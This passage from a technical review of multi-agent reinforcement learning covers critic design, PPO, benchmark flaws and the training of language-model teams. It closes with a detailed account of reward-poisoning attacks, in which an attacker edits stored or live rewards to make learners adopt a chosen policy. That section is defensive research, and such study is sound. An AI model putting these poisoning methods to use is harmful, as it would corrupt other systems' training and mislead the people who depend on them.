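Despite its central critic, COMA did clearly worse than independent Q-learning in the same comparison. Rashid and colleagues attribute this to COMA having to learn from experience collected under the current policies, whereas Q-learning can reuse old experience. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of centralisation, but there are also theoretical reasons why a central critic may not help.

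One problem with central critics is variance. When the row player takes action 2 in the climbing game against a random partner, a local critic that has learned the average always returns −5.7. A central critic returns −30, 7 or 6, depending on the partner's action. These values also average −5.7, but their standard deviation is 17, and subtracting COMA's baseline reduces it only to 16. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that once both kinds of critic have converged, they give the same policy gradient on average, but the gradient from the central critic is at least as noisy.

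The central critic's advantage comes before convergence. If the partner stops choosing at random, the local critic has to learn a new average to replace −5.7, while the central critic's three values are still correct. Which critic trains more stably therefore depends on how fast the partners change and how much their actions vary.

A critic can also be biased if it receives the state but not the agents' histories. Suppose the one-agent tiger problem had an extra action, doing nothing, with a reward of 0. Listening would still be worthwhile, because an agent that listens twice, then opens a door if the sounds match and does nothing otherwise, earns 3.0 on average. But suppose the critic V(s) receives only the tiger's position. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the state has the same value before and after, and the learning signal r + γV(s′) − V(s) doesn't include the benefit of the new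 information. If the agent treats the two doors alike, both states have the same value and every action gets credit only for its immediate reward, so doing nothing always looks better than listening.

*A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) showed that state-based critics can bias the policy gradient, and can increase its variance even when they don't bias it. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) therefore calls the state-based critic in the COMA paper incorrect. Giving the critic both the state and the history removes the bias.

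*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines more broadly what a learner gains from seeing the state only during training. A common method, *expert distillation*, trains an expert that sees the state, then trains a student with ordinary observations to imitate it. In the tiger problem, the expert never listens, because it can see the tiger. The student would copy it and open a door at random on the first turn, which averages −45. Cai and colleagues proved that a distilled policy can remain suboptimal even with infinite data.

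Distillation works under the *deterministic filter* condition. This requires that the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the current state, and that the first observation reveals the initial state. A learner can then recover the state step by step, and the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially.

They also found a weakness in the ordinary algorithm that pairs a privileged critic with a history-based policy. It does little computation per episode, so a problem that requires a lot of computation also requires a lot of data. They concluded that, under "standard hardness assumptions", the algorithm needs more than polynomially many episodes on observable problems. If those assumptions include the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, the proof is still valid as a conditional result but no longer shows that the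 algorithm is inefficient.

Cai and colleagues' positive results don't need a hardness assumption. Their algorithm first learns to estimate the hidden state from a short window of history, then averages the critic's values over that estimate. It needs polynomially many episodes and quasipolynomial time on observable problems. They extended the approach to several agents, provided the agents share suitable information. Privileged information is therefore provably useful, but adding the state to a critic's input does not by itself guarantee the benefit.

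### Independent learners catch up

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent algorithm, unexpectedly matched these specialised methods. In PPO, an agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, improves the policy over a few passes through that batch, and then discards it. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let A be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

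min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A)

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and c is often 0.2. For a good action, this removes any gain from raising the probability by more than 20% in one update.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested PPO with independent learners, each with only a local critic, in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* They found that this method could match or outperform the leading methods with joint training, with little tuning. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022) tested both independent PPO and MAPPO, a version with a central critic, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*. Both were competitive with methods such as QMIX and MADDPG on SMAC and several other benchmarks.

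Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested that PPO is robust to some forms of non-stationarity. This is plausible because clipping makes each agent's environment change more slowly. If robot 2 can raise its probability of entering by only about a fifth per update, it needs seven updates to go from 20% to 70%, and robot 1 can adapt during those updates. However, clipping isn't a hard limit, and it applies to each agent separately. If five agents each raise an action's probability by 20%, the probability of their joint action rises by a factor of about 2.5.

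PPO also avoids most of the staleness problem by discarding old batches. In theory, independent policy gradients should also behave better than independent Q-learning. Amato explains that when teammates share a reward and all update at the same time on the same episodes, their separate gradient steps add up to a gradient step for the whole team. The basic algorithm is therefore guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, though that optimum can be poor, as in the climbing game.

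Yu and colleagues instead emphasised implementation. They found that results depended on the scaling of value targets, the critic's inputs, the number of times each batch was reused, the tightness of the clipping and the batch size. Earlier comparisons may therefore have underrated PPO because researchers had not set it up well for teams. These explanations are compatible, and the benchmark itself also had a problem.

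### A benchmark that hardly needed observations

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) trained agents on SMAC battles with policies that depended on the time step and not on anything the units observed. These agents still won a non-trivial share of battles in many scenarios. Each scenario starts with the same units in the same places, so a fixed sequence of moves can work well. SMAC does have the partial observability and randomness that Rashid and colleagues listed among its features. The enemy's behaviour and the delays between shots vary from battle to battle, but in many scenarios this variation was so small that agents could win without reacting to it.

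A high SMAC score is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle hidden information. It is also weak evidence about whether a central critic is worth using under partial observability, since agents that can follow a memorised plan don't need to infer much about their partners.

Ellis and colleagues built a replacement, SMACv2, which varies the starting positions and unit types from battle to battle and gives each unit type its own sight and firing ranges instead of the fixed 9 and 6. Agents have to handle combinations they haven't met in training, so a single memorised sequence won't work. Because random starts alone don't guarantee that hidden information matters, Ellis and colleagues also added a version with stricter limits on what each agent sees. Other benchmarks can use the same check by training a control group of agents that receive no observations.

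### Seeds, run length and two studies from October 2026

Rashid and colleagues recommend training each method five times on SMAC and reporting the median win rate, along with the 25th and 75th percentiles. They chose the median to limit the influence of outliers. The median suits comparisons of typical performance, but in research on instability the outliers may be the main result. If four runs win about 93% of battles and the fifth collapses to 0%, the median is still about 93% and the percentiles barely move. The mean falls to about 74%, and a plot of all five runs would show the failure.

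Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) also used five seeds in *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a city with six charging stations, each deciding whether to accept a vehicle without seeing the state of the other stations. Across 200 training episodes per seed, stations trained with QMIX accepted 94.0% of requests and independent Q-learners accepted 72.4%. Acceptance rates at individual stations ranged from 93.5% to 94.7% with QMIX and from 65.7% to 77.2% with independent learning.

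QMIX did better in all five seeds, but the p-value was 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value the exact Wilcoxon test can give with five pairs. The difference is large and consistent enough to take seriously, at least for this one simulated network. However, the averages cover all of training, so both a slow start and a poor final policy worsen the independent learners' averages.

It is much less clear that central training caused the difference. The independent learners stored their values in tables with 1,152 states and used a discount factor of 0.95, while the QMIX stations used neural networks with shared weights and a discount factor of 0.99. Moumni and colleagues removed components one at a time to separate the causes, but they used one seed and 50 episodes, and every version still compared tables with networks. A fairer control would train the same neural networks independently, without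 the mixing network.

In the same small test, independent learners earned 0.517 per decision when they copied some of one another's experience into their buffers, and 0.561 when they didn't. Moumni and colleagues suggest that data from a fast charger can be misleading when used to train a slow one. This would resemble the staleness problem, except that the experience would come from a different station rather than an earlier time. A test with one seed can't establish that explanation.

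*Opponent modelling*, in which a learner predicts another agent's behaviour or goals, is a different way to deal with hidden partners. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), a conference paper released in October 2026, tested it with much longer runs of 30,000 episodes but only three seeds per configuration. Two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid and see only cells within a distance of 2 or 5. One deep Q-learner received the usual observations, while another also received a map of where its opponent was probably heading, produced by a separate network trained beforehand on simulated games.

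The plain learner was often unstable when its training target looked only one step ahead, as in the deep Q-learning formula above. On the map with sparser food, one of its three runs collapsed at the shorter range of vision. At the longer range, all three finished with 37% to 46% of the food an even match would give them. No run with the opponent model collapsed on either map. Using targets that added up three steps of actual rewards, which takes less computation than an opponent model, also helped a great deal. With these targets, the plain learner reached 77% to 88% of the even-match amount on the sparser map, compared with 95% to 99.9% for the learner with the opponent model.

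Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the predicted map after training. With three-step targets, the advantage over the plain learner disappeared in five of six comparisons on the sparser map, so the trained policy had been relying on the predictions. With one-step targets, where training was unstable, some advantage remained in all six, so part of the benefit had come from smoother training.

Three seeds are too few to estimate how often a method fails. A method that collapses in a third of its runs would show no collapse in three seeds about 30% of the time. The absence of collapses across all the configurations is better evidence than the result from any single configuration. Petran and Edelkamp left the collapsed run out of their paired averages, which leaves two pairs in that configuration and probably understates the gap. The opponent model also used past observations that the plain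 learner did not have, so memory may account for some of the improvement.

The opponents followed fixed rules throughout, so the experiment tests whether prediction helps with hidden information but doesn't cover the case where the other agent is also learning. In preliminary experiments, learning did not converge when agents trained against each other with full observations.

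## Teams of language models trained together

Developers now give several language models, or several copies of one model, different jobs and train them further as a team. Unlike a StarCraft unit, which begins training by acting at random, these models can already search, calculate and write instructions. Each agent observes only its *context*, the text it has received and written so far, and its action is the next stretch of text. It can't read its teammates' contexts, only what they pass on. If the team shares a reward, its task is therefore a Dec-POMDP, and what a teammate's message implies can change as that teammate learns, as with the sounds in the tiger problem.

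In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a team of three agents to answer questions with a search engine. A verifier calls a search agent until it judges that the team has enough evidence, then calls an answer agent to write the reply. The whole team gets one reward, based on that reply.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Many developers train language models with *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts at the same task. For a single model it works as follows:

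1. The model makes several attempts at one task, say eight.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, A = (R − m) / s, where R is its score and m and s are the group's mean and standard deviation.
4. It raises the probability of the text in attempts with positive advantages and lowers it in the others, with PPO's clipping to limit each update.

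If six of the eight attempts succeed, the mean score m is 0.75 and the standard deviation s is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight attempts get the same score, that task provides no learning signal.

The simplest way to extend GRPO to a team is to treat the whole team's work as one attempt and apply that attempt's advantage to everything the agents wrote. But comparing attempts is less fair for a team than for one model. *Stronger-MAS* points out that GRPO's grouping assumptions fail in teams because prompts differ by role and turn. Some agents also act more often than others, and Feng and colleagues worked out how this affects the size of the agents' updates.

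### When one baseline serves several roles

Suppose the search team makes ten attempts at a question. Nine succeed after a single search each. In the tenth, the verifier keeps asking for more evidence, and the team fails after nine searches. Over the ten attempts, the reward has mean m = 0.9 and standard deviation s = 0.3. But half of the search agent's 18 steps belong to the failed attempt, so over its own steps the mean is mₖ = 0.5 and the standard deviation is sₖ = 0.5.

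Feng and colleagues proved that using the team's m and s multiplies the average squared size of agent k's gradient by

(sₖ² + (mₖ − m)²) / s²

plus a correction for any correlation between rewards and gradient sizes, which they found was usually small. For the search agent, the factor is (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09, or about 4.6. Its typical gradient is therefore about 2.1 times as large as it would be with a factor of 1. One can check this from the advantages: each search in a successful attempt gets 0.33 and each search in the failed one gets −3, and the squares average 4.6.

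The answer agent acts once per attempt, so its factor is 1. An agent that acted only in the successful attempts would have a factor of 0.11. No single learning rate suits all three.

This problem differs from non-stationarity because it can occur even when the other agents aren't learning. If the verifier and the answer agent were frozen, the search agent's factor would still be 4.6 on these ten attempts. A single model would also have this problem if it took more steps in failed attempts and every step counted equally. Teams are more prone to it because their roles differ in how often they act and in which attempts they act.

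When rewards are pass or fail, the factor also can't exceed G − 1 in a group of G attempts, which is 4 for the groups of five that Feng and colleagues used for search. Their theorem that gradients can grow without limit requires the factor to grow without limit too, so it doesn't apply to groups with pass-or-fail rewards. In the groups of five, the mismatch can at most double an agent's typical gradient. A larger spike must also have another cause, such as gradients that were already larger before the rewards scaled them.

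Feng and colleagues observed gradient spikes when they trained a search team of three agents, each with its own three-billion-parameter model. The search agent had the largest spikes, early in training and again around the middle. The answer agent's gradient spiked at the beginning, and the verifier's had smaller peaks.

Their remedy is to compute each agent's advantages from its own mean and standard deviation, mₖ and sₖ. The factor is then 1 for every agent, and the search agent's advantages in the example become +1 and −1. With this change, all three agents' gradients stayed lower and much smoother.

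The benefit was clearest in a team whose agents used separate seven-billion-parameter models. Under ordinary GRPO, this team learned to stop calling the search agent and averaged 28.0% correct across seven sets of questions. A single agent trained with GRPO on the same model got 42.1%, so the model could learn the task with that algorithm. Normalising with each agent's own mean raised the team's score to 39.1%, with its own standard deviation to 42.9%, and with both to 43.8%. Only the normalisation changed between these runs, which is good evidence that it affected the scores. With both changes, the team scored only 1.7 points higher than the single agent.

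Feng and colleagues report a 15.2% relative improvement on search. The mean score across four set-ups rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but three quarters of that rise came from the team that had stopped searching. The other three gained between about 1 and 2.4 percentage points. In mathematics, where a solver proposed answers and a verifier accepted them or sent them back, the gains were 2.2 to 4.5 points.

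Separate baselines also discard some information. If the search agent acted only in failed attempts, its own mean reward and all its advantages would be 0, so it would learn nothing from those failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve credit assignment across agents and turns.

### Freezing everyone but the manager

Per-agent baselines correct the size of updates, but all the agents still learn at once. Developers can also limit which agents learn. Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL* describes a training framework that lets users choose which roles learn and how to assign credit.

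Moonshot AI took the most restrictive approach. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an *orchestrator* that splits a task into parts, creates subagents to work on them in parallel and combines the results. It can run up to 100 subagents, according to the company's product site. Only the orchestrator learns, while the subagents are frozen copies from earlier in training. Because the orchestrator treats their output as observations, it faces a single-agent problem, although a partially observable one.

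Moonshot said it avoided joint training because of instability and the credit assignment problem. It still describes the subagents' feedback as "non-stationary", which is odd because the subagents were frozen and so didn't change through learning. However, Moonshot did start with small subagents and later switch to larger ones.

Freezing the subagents did not prevent poor solutions. The orchestrator often fell into *serial collapse*, doing all the work itself. This resembles the climbing game, because delegation helps only once the orchestrator has learned to delegate well. Moonshot added a bonus for creating subagents, but this encouraged the orchestrator to create many of them without dividing the work sensibly. A second bonus, for subtasks that the subagents completed, counteracted this. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training, so that the final policy would be optimized only for the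 task.

Moonshot also changed how it measured time, counting only the slowest subagent when several run in parallel. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 10, 20 and 30 steps, the total is 31 steps instead of 61. Creating more subagents therefore saves time only if it shortens the longest job.

On broad searches, the trained system scored 79.0% against 72.8% for a single agent, on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect items. It was also up to 4.5 times faster. This comparison shows that the frozen design works, but not how much instability it avoided, because the baseline was a single agent rather than a jointly trained team. The frozen subagents also can't adapt to the orchestrator. If their reports tend to omit what it needs, the orchestrator can only learn to give them better instructions.

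### Taking turns

In alternating training, the agents take turns learning. If two corridor robots that always enter updated at the same time, both would switch to waiting. If robot 1 updates first and starts waiting, the corridor is free for robot 2, which can keep entering.

*EviDARL* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions whose answers are spread over several tables. An evidence agent sees each table's column names and one sample row, and writes a program that extracts the relevant data from the full tables. An answer agent then reasons from the result. If the program fails or the evidence is insufficient, the answer agent reads the full tables instead.

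The evidence agent determines what the answer agent sees, and most of its reward comes from the answer agent's success. Li and colleagues first trained both agents on examples from a stronger model. They then alternated between training the answer agent and the evidence agent, freezing one while training the other. The agents shared an eight-billion-parameter model, but each had its own small set of trainable weights.

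On one benchmark, the alternating stage raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 67.8%. On questions about two tables, the alternating pair reached 70.6%, compared with 62.0% for a single policy that did both jobs with comparably detailed rewards. On questions about three tables, the pair reached 61.8% and the single policy 57.8%. These results support splitting the work between two agents, but they are weaker evidence for training the agents in turns. Li and colleagues state that updating both at once would be unstable, but their main experiments don't test this.

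Training the agents in turns doesn't guarantee convergence, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In matching pennies, two players who take turns choosing their best reply cycle forever. If both agents received exactly the same reward, successful turns would keep raising it until the agents reached an equilibrium, possibly a poor one, as in Nair and colleagues' search on the tiger problem. But the evidence agent also earns reward for keeping relevant columns, so the two objectives differ slightly. Training also takes longer because one agent is always waiting. Li and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

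### Small steps in sequence

*Sequential Agent Tuning* (SAT; Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the turns much shorter. In each stage, the team collects one batch of attempts, and SAT then updates every agent once, one at a time. Each update takes into account the changes just made to earlier agents. SAT also limits how much each agent's policy can change. The KL divergence between the agent's old and new policies, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, can be at most δ in every state.

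They prove a lower bound on how much the team improves. For one agent's update, it is the estimated gain minus

2γA√(δ/2) / (1 − γ)²

and minus further terms for estimation error. Here γ is the discount factor and A is the largest possible advantage of any action. The subtracted amount allows for the team ending up in different situations once the agent's policy has changed. Over a stage, the amounts for all the agents add up.

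This result does not guarantee steady improvement in ordinary settings, although it is presented that way. Xie and colleagues also prove that a single update can gain at most A√(2δ) / (1 − γ). The ratio of the penalty to this maximum gain is γ / (1 − γ), which is 19 when γ = 0.95 and 99 when γ = 0.99. At these values the penalty far exceeds any possible gain, so the bound only limits how much performance can fall. It can prove an improvement only if γ is below 0.5. Smaller steps don't help, because the penalty and the maximum gain shrink at the same rate.

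SAT may still be stable in practice. Xie and colleagues found that the first stage failed to improve monotonically at a rate of 2.7% for a team of three four-billion-parameter models. When they replaced two of the three with eight-billion-parameter versions and continued training, a combined score rose by 10.4 points, compared with 10.0 when they trained the same mixture from scratch. The swap therefore worked about as well as starting again, and the larger models probably account for most of the gain.

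The comparison with larger models is harder to rely on. Xie and colleagues say in their abstract that the small team beat a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Their main table gives the small team 86.3% on the 2024 problems and a team of three Llama models 70.3%, but their text reverses these scores. The abstract's claim fits the table, but the starting score in the swapping experiment matches the lower set of results, so it is unclear which team earned which scores.

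SAT can't update agents in parallel within a stage, and its small steps can slow learning. It also reuses the stage's batch after some agents have changed, so the data is slightly stale. SAT corrects for this by reweighting the old data and capping the weights, much as Foerster and colleagues did with their StarCraft replay buffer.

### One policy and one reward

In *s3* (November 2026), Jha, Faria and colleagues let every agent learn at once but gave them all the same policy and reward. A team is four copies of one small model, with no leader, assigned roles or fixed turns. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and can message one teammate or all of them. It sees its teammates' reasoning and the results of their actions only if they share them.

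The team's reward is

R = S(1 − 0.25u)

where S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, and u is the fraction of its total text allowance that the team used. A successful team that used half its allowance gets 0.875. For each problem, eight separate teams make an attempt, and GRPO compares the teams with one another. Everything the members of a team wrote gets that team's advantage.

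The update gives each team equal weight, regardless of how much its members wrote, so a long failed attempt can't dominate and the mismatch in the search example doesn't arise. Because the agents share a policy and a reward, no agent's update works against a teammate's interests, though the team may still stop at a poor solution, as in the climbing game.

Jha and colleagues used two tasks. In number sorting, each agent receives one private number, and at least one agent must submit all four numbers in order, so they have to communicate. In room search, the agents look for an exit among 27 dead-end rooms in identical copies of a maze. Any agent could find the exit alone, but messages can prevent repeated work. The models had 0.6 billion parameters for sorting and 1.7 billion for room search. Both trained for 200 updates, and the room-search agents first imitated scripted demonstrations.

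The controls had the same number of agent attempts per update and the same text allowance per agent. The table shows how often four agents solved new problems. In the last row, four agents that had trained alone searched independently, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them found the exit.

| Training | Number sorting | Room search |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual rewards | 12.5% | 90.6% |
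| Imitating successful teams | 34.9% | not tested |
| Team reward, no messages | not tested | 70.3% |
| Trained alone | not applicable | 80.2% |

Individual rewards badly hurt performance on number sorting because an agent earned nothing by telling others its number. With individual rewards, the share of agents that read their messages before sending their own number rose to 48% during training, while with a team reward it fell to 0.4%. Late in training with individual rewards, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. But an agent that sent no messages lowered its team's chance of success by about six percentage points. In about three quarters of the failures, at least one agent had sent nothing.

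The agents don't seem to have reasoned their way to staying silent. In 47% of turns, silent agents' written reasoning included a plan to send their number, and it mentioned reward or credit in only 1%. Interruptions were a major cause. When a teammate's message arrived during an agent's first turn, the agent never sent its own number in 54% of cases, compared with 16% otherwise. Individual rewards created little training pressure against this habit. With a team reward, the agents learned to broadcast their numbers before any message could interrupt them.

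A shared policy alone therefore doesn't protect cooperation. Weng and Lee's 900 agents also shared a policy but received individual payoffs, and their cooperation declined too. In room search, individual rewards did no harm, because a teammate's report helps the agent that receives it find the exit.

The results for room search were less dramatic. Messages clearly helped, but most of the team's ability came from the demonstrations, which had already brought success to 84.9% before reinforcement learning. Without demonstrations, the team reached 13.5%, about the same as agents trained alone. With demonstrations, the team's 9.4-point lead over agents trained alone was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although a 7.3-point lead with six agents was.

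In number sorting, the policy trained with four agents also worked in some larger teams. It outscored the policy trained with individual rewards by 55 points with eight agents and 18 with twelve, but every method did poorly with sixteen.

Jha and colleagues trained each version only once and averaged its score over six evaluation seeds, with 32 problems per seed. The margins of error, two or three points, therefore don't include variation between training runs. The 81-point gap in number sorting is far too large to be evaluation noise, and the message records offer a convincing explanation for it. The failure rate of training with a team reward is unknown.

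A team reward doesn't separate each agent's contribution, so if one agent repeats a useless message in a successful team, training reinforces that message too. Jha and colleagues rely on comparisons between many teams to cancel out such accidents, and they note that the signal gets noisier as teams grow. Agents that share one policy also can't develop separate skills in separate models, as the search team's agents could.

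### Instability that a single model has too

Some of the instability in these systems would remain if there were only one agent. To save time, Jha and colleagues generated new attempts while the training program was still updating the model, so the data could be up to four updates old. In room search, they also used 8-bit weights to generate text and 16-bit weights to compute updates. Both choices made the policy that generated the text differ from the policy being trained.

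They corrected for this with importance weights, as in the StarCraft work, but calculated one for each *token* (a word or part of a word) that the agent itself wrote. They ignored tokens with weights below 0.2 or above 5. Ignoring these tokens introduces a bias that can build up over training, so they estimated the bias from 32 sampled tokens at each point in the text and subtracted it. Agents that train alone face the same problem.

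In a team, old data is out of date in a second way. The importance weight adjusts for the token an agent wrote, but not for the messages it was replying to, which its teammates might no longer send. Foerster and colleagues studied this kind of staleness in StarCraft.

One could separate the causes by repeating an unstable run with all but one agent frozen and everything else unchanged. Any instability that disappeared would have come from the partners' learning. The main comparisons here instead changed the baseline (Feng and colleagues), merged two policies into one (Li and colleagues), or changed the reward and the messages (Jha and colleagues). They show that each of these choices matters, but they don't show how much of the instability in language-model teams comes from agents learning at the same time.

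## Corrupted rewards in multi-agent training data

In the cases so far, the agents received correct rewards, and the instability came from how they learned or from what they couldn't observe. Rewards can also be wrong, by accident or because an attacker has altered them. Either way, the learner cannot directly tell a false reward from a true one.

### An accident: rewards that changed every episode

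Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an operator to be able to steer a team in plain language while it trained. A small language model turned the operator's instruction into five weights, one for each feature of the situation, such as how well the team covered its targets. The weighted sum of the features, Φ(s), scored each state, and every step's reward gained an extra term:

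F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based reward shaping*. If the weights stay fixed, the discounted terms cancel over an episode, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. For example, with γ = 1, an agent that walks from A to B and back receives a total shaping reward of zero.

Keddouri and colleagues trained teams with QMIX, the value-mixing method from the StarCraft section, for 100,000 episodes on each of five seeds. In one condition the language model issued new weights before every episode. In a second, each new set of weights moved the old ones only 20% of the way, and in a third the weights stayed frozen for long phases. A fourth group had no shaping. The extra term averaged about 5% of the ordinary reward. The table gives success rates:

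| Task | No shaping | New weights every episode | Smoothed | Frozen in phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 74.4% | 15.2% | 86.7% | 84.1% |
| Foraging | 0.1% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| StarCraft, three marines | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

In Simple Spread, three agents must each cover a different landmark. All five seeds collapsed when the weights kept changing, ending between 11.7% and 18.0%. The smoothed and frozen versions used the same features and language model, so shaping itself was not the cause. Training did not collapse in the other two tasks. In foraging, the agents almost never found food without shaping, and even shaping with changing weights was far better than none.

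Keddouri and colleagues attribute the collapse to four effects: the shaping terms no longer cancel, the replay buffer mixes rewards computed with different weights, the objective changes faster than the agents can learn, and the value targets become noisy. The buffer held 5,000 episodes. If it contains a step from A to B worth +2 under one set of weights and a step from B to A worth −1 under another, going from A to B and back appears to earn 1 per round trip.

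Their results don't establish which effect mattered. The weights changed only between episodes, so the terms still cancelled within each one, and any inconsistency arose when the learner combined steps from different episodes. Smoothing also does little about old rewards in the buffer. After the operator changes the instruction, 89% of the change reaches the smoothed weights within ten episodes, while the buffer goes back 5,000 episodes. The success of smoothing therefore suggests that rapid fluctuation in the weights did more harm than outdated rewards. But a one-seed test of other smoothing rates showed no consistent pattern. Final success was 42% when the weights moved 10% of the way each episode, 86% at 20%, 57.5% at 30% and 85% at 50%.

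In a further experiment, Keddouri and colleagues took a trained team with 80% success, fixed the weights to match a new instruction and trained for 5,000 more episodes. Success fell to 0.5% or less for all three instructions they tried, even though the weights no longer changed. This drop is harder to explain, and restarting the training may itself have caused it, since they report no run that continued with the old weights.

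The researchers left tests of buffer size and update frequency to future work. When they replaced QMIX's mixing network with a plain sum of the agents' values, changing weights lowered success only from 80.0% to 75.2%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points in both conditions. The collapse may therefore depend on QMIX as much as on the rewards. Still, anyone who could write to those weights could have ruined the Simple Spread team's performance with a signal that looks small compared with the ordinary reward.

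### Editing a stored dataset

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who deliberately corrupts rewards in *offline* learning, where agents learn from a fixed record of past play and can't collect more. The attacker reads the whole dataset and may change any reward before the learners see it, but doesn't change the states or actions. It tries to make the learners adopt a particular joint policy while keeping the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards as small as possible.

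The attacker doesn't know which algorithm the learners use. Wu and colleagues therefore make the target actions a *dominant strategy equilibrium*, which is stronger than a Nash equilibrium because each agent's action is best whatever the others do. They require this in every state, by at least a small margin. Any learner that avoids actions that are always worse will then choose the target actions. Since careful learners allow for sampling error, the target actions must be dominant in every game that is statistically plausible given the altered data. Finding the smallest changes that achieve this is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

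Wu and colleagues use a small game to explain why an attacker shouldn't treat each learner separately. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is dominant for both players. It gives the row player a reward of 3 instead of 2 if the column player chooses action 1, and 1 instead of 0 otherwise. An attacker who wants both to choose action 1 does not need to change any rewards, so the cost is zero.

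Now suppose that each player's data contains only its own actions and rewards. Action 1 appears to earn either 3 or 1, and action 2 either 2 or 0. Which action looks better depends on how often each pair of actions occurs in the data. If the players chose (1, 1) 20 times, (1, 2) 80 times, (2, 1) 80 times and (2, 2) 20 times, action 1 averages (20 × 3 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.4 and action 2 averages (80 × 2 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 1.6. An attacker who reasons about each player alone would alter each player's recorded rewards by a total of at least 20 to close this gap, which disappears once the partner's action is visible.

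Hiding the partner's action can also reduce how much an attacker must change the rewards. Suppose the attacker wants both players to choose action 2. If the players see each other's actions, the attacker has to overturn a one-point advantage in both columns and both rows, which requires changing the rewards by at least 80 in total with these counts. If they don't, no change is needed because action 2 already looks better. Both players will choose it and earn 0 each instead of 3, even without an attacker. Partial observability therefore changes which policies are easy to install.

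#### How the cost grows

For a fixed game, the total change an attacker must make to the rewards grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, because shifting an average by the same amount takes twice as much change when there are twice as many records. More data also narrows the learners' margins of error, so the attacker has to shift each average slightly less.

The number of agents can matter far more. Wu and colleagues construct datasets in which the rewards are the opposite of what the attacker needs. Let n be the number of agents, A the number of actions each has, and N the number of times each joint action appears. If rewards lie between −b and b, the cost in a one-state, one-turn game is at least

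N · n · Aⁿ⁻¹ · 2b

plus terms for the learners' uncertainty and the required margin. With two actions each, the factor n · Aⁿ⁻¹ is 4 for two agents and 5,120 for ten.

This exponential growth protects the learners less than it seems to, because the dataset grows just as fast. The dataset must contain every joint action, so it holds N · n · Aⁿ individual rewards. Dividing the attacker's total change to the rewards by this number gives an average change of 2b/A per reward, regardless of the number of agents. With two actions, the average is b, half the full range. At the other extreme, the attacker doesn't have to change any rewards if the target is already dominant by a large enough margin, again regardless of the number of agents.

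Another reason the attack requires large changes to the rewards is that the attacker assumes little about the learners. In a later paper, *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibria for Markov Games*, the attacker only needs the target to be the unique Nash equilibrium, in two-player zero-sum games. In both cases, every plausible game must have the property the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues proved that if even one joint action is missing from the data, their attack is not guaranteed to work on some learners. They offer no defence but suggest looking for one in robust statistics.

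### Changing rewards while agents learn

Attacks on online learning, where agents generate their own experience, can have a much lower cost. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) place the attacker between the agents and the environment, where it sees every state, action and reward and can change the rewards before the agents receive them. They call an attack efficient and successful if both its total cost and the number of times the agents depart from the target grow more slowly than the number of steps T.

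This is possible because the attacker has to intervene only when an agent departs from the target policy, which agents that learn well do less and less often. Under suitable conditions, Liu and Lai bound the total manipulation by m²R(T)/η, where m is the number of agents, R(T) bounds each agent's regret and η is the margin by which the target appears better. The no-regret guarantee that makes an algorithm attractive therefore also limits how much manipulation the attack needs. If regret grows like √T, the bound grows only tenfold when the number of steps grows a hundredfold.

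Liu and Lai proved that attacks that change only rewards don't always work. If the altered average rewards must stay within their normal range, say 0 to 1, then for some games and target policies no such attack can succeed with only small total changes, even if the attacker knows the whole game. For example, suppose the target action gives some agent an average reward of 0. The attacker can't lower the rewards of other actions below 0, so to make the target action look strictly better, the attacker must raise its reward by a fixed amount every time the agent takes it, and the total change keeps growing. Rejecting out-of-range rewards is therefore a useful check, though it won't stop attacks that use other target policies.

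An attacker that can both change rewards and replace the agents' actions before they reach the environment is much more powerful than one that can only change rewards. With little manipulation, it can force any no-regret learners to follow a target policy without knowing the game or their algorithms, provided the policy gives every agent a positive reward. Liu and Lai left defences to future work.

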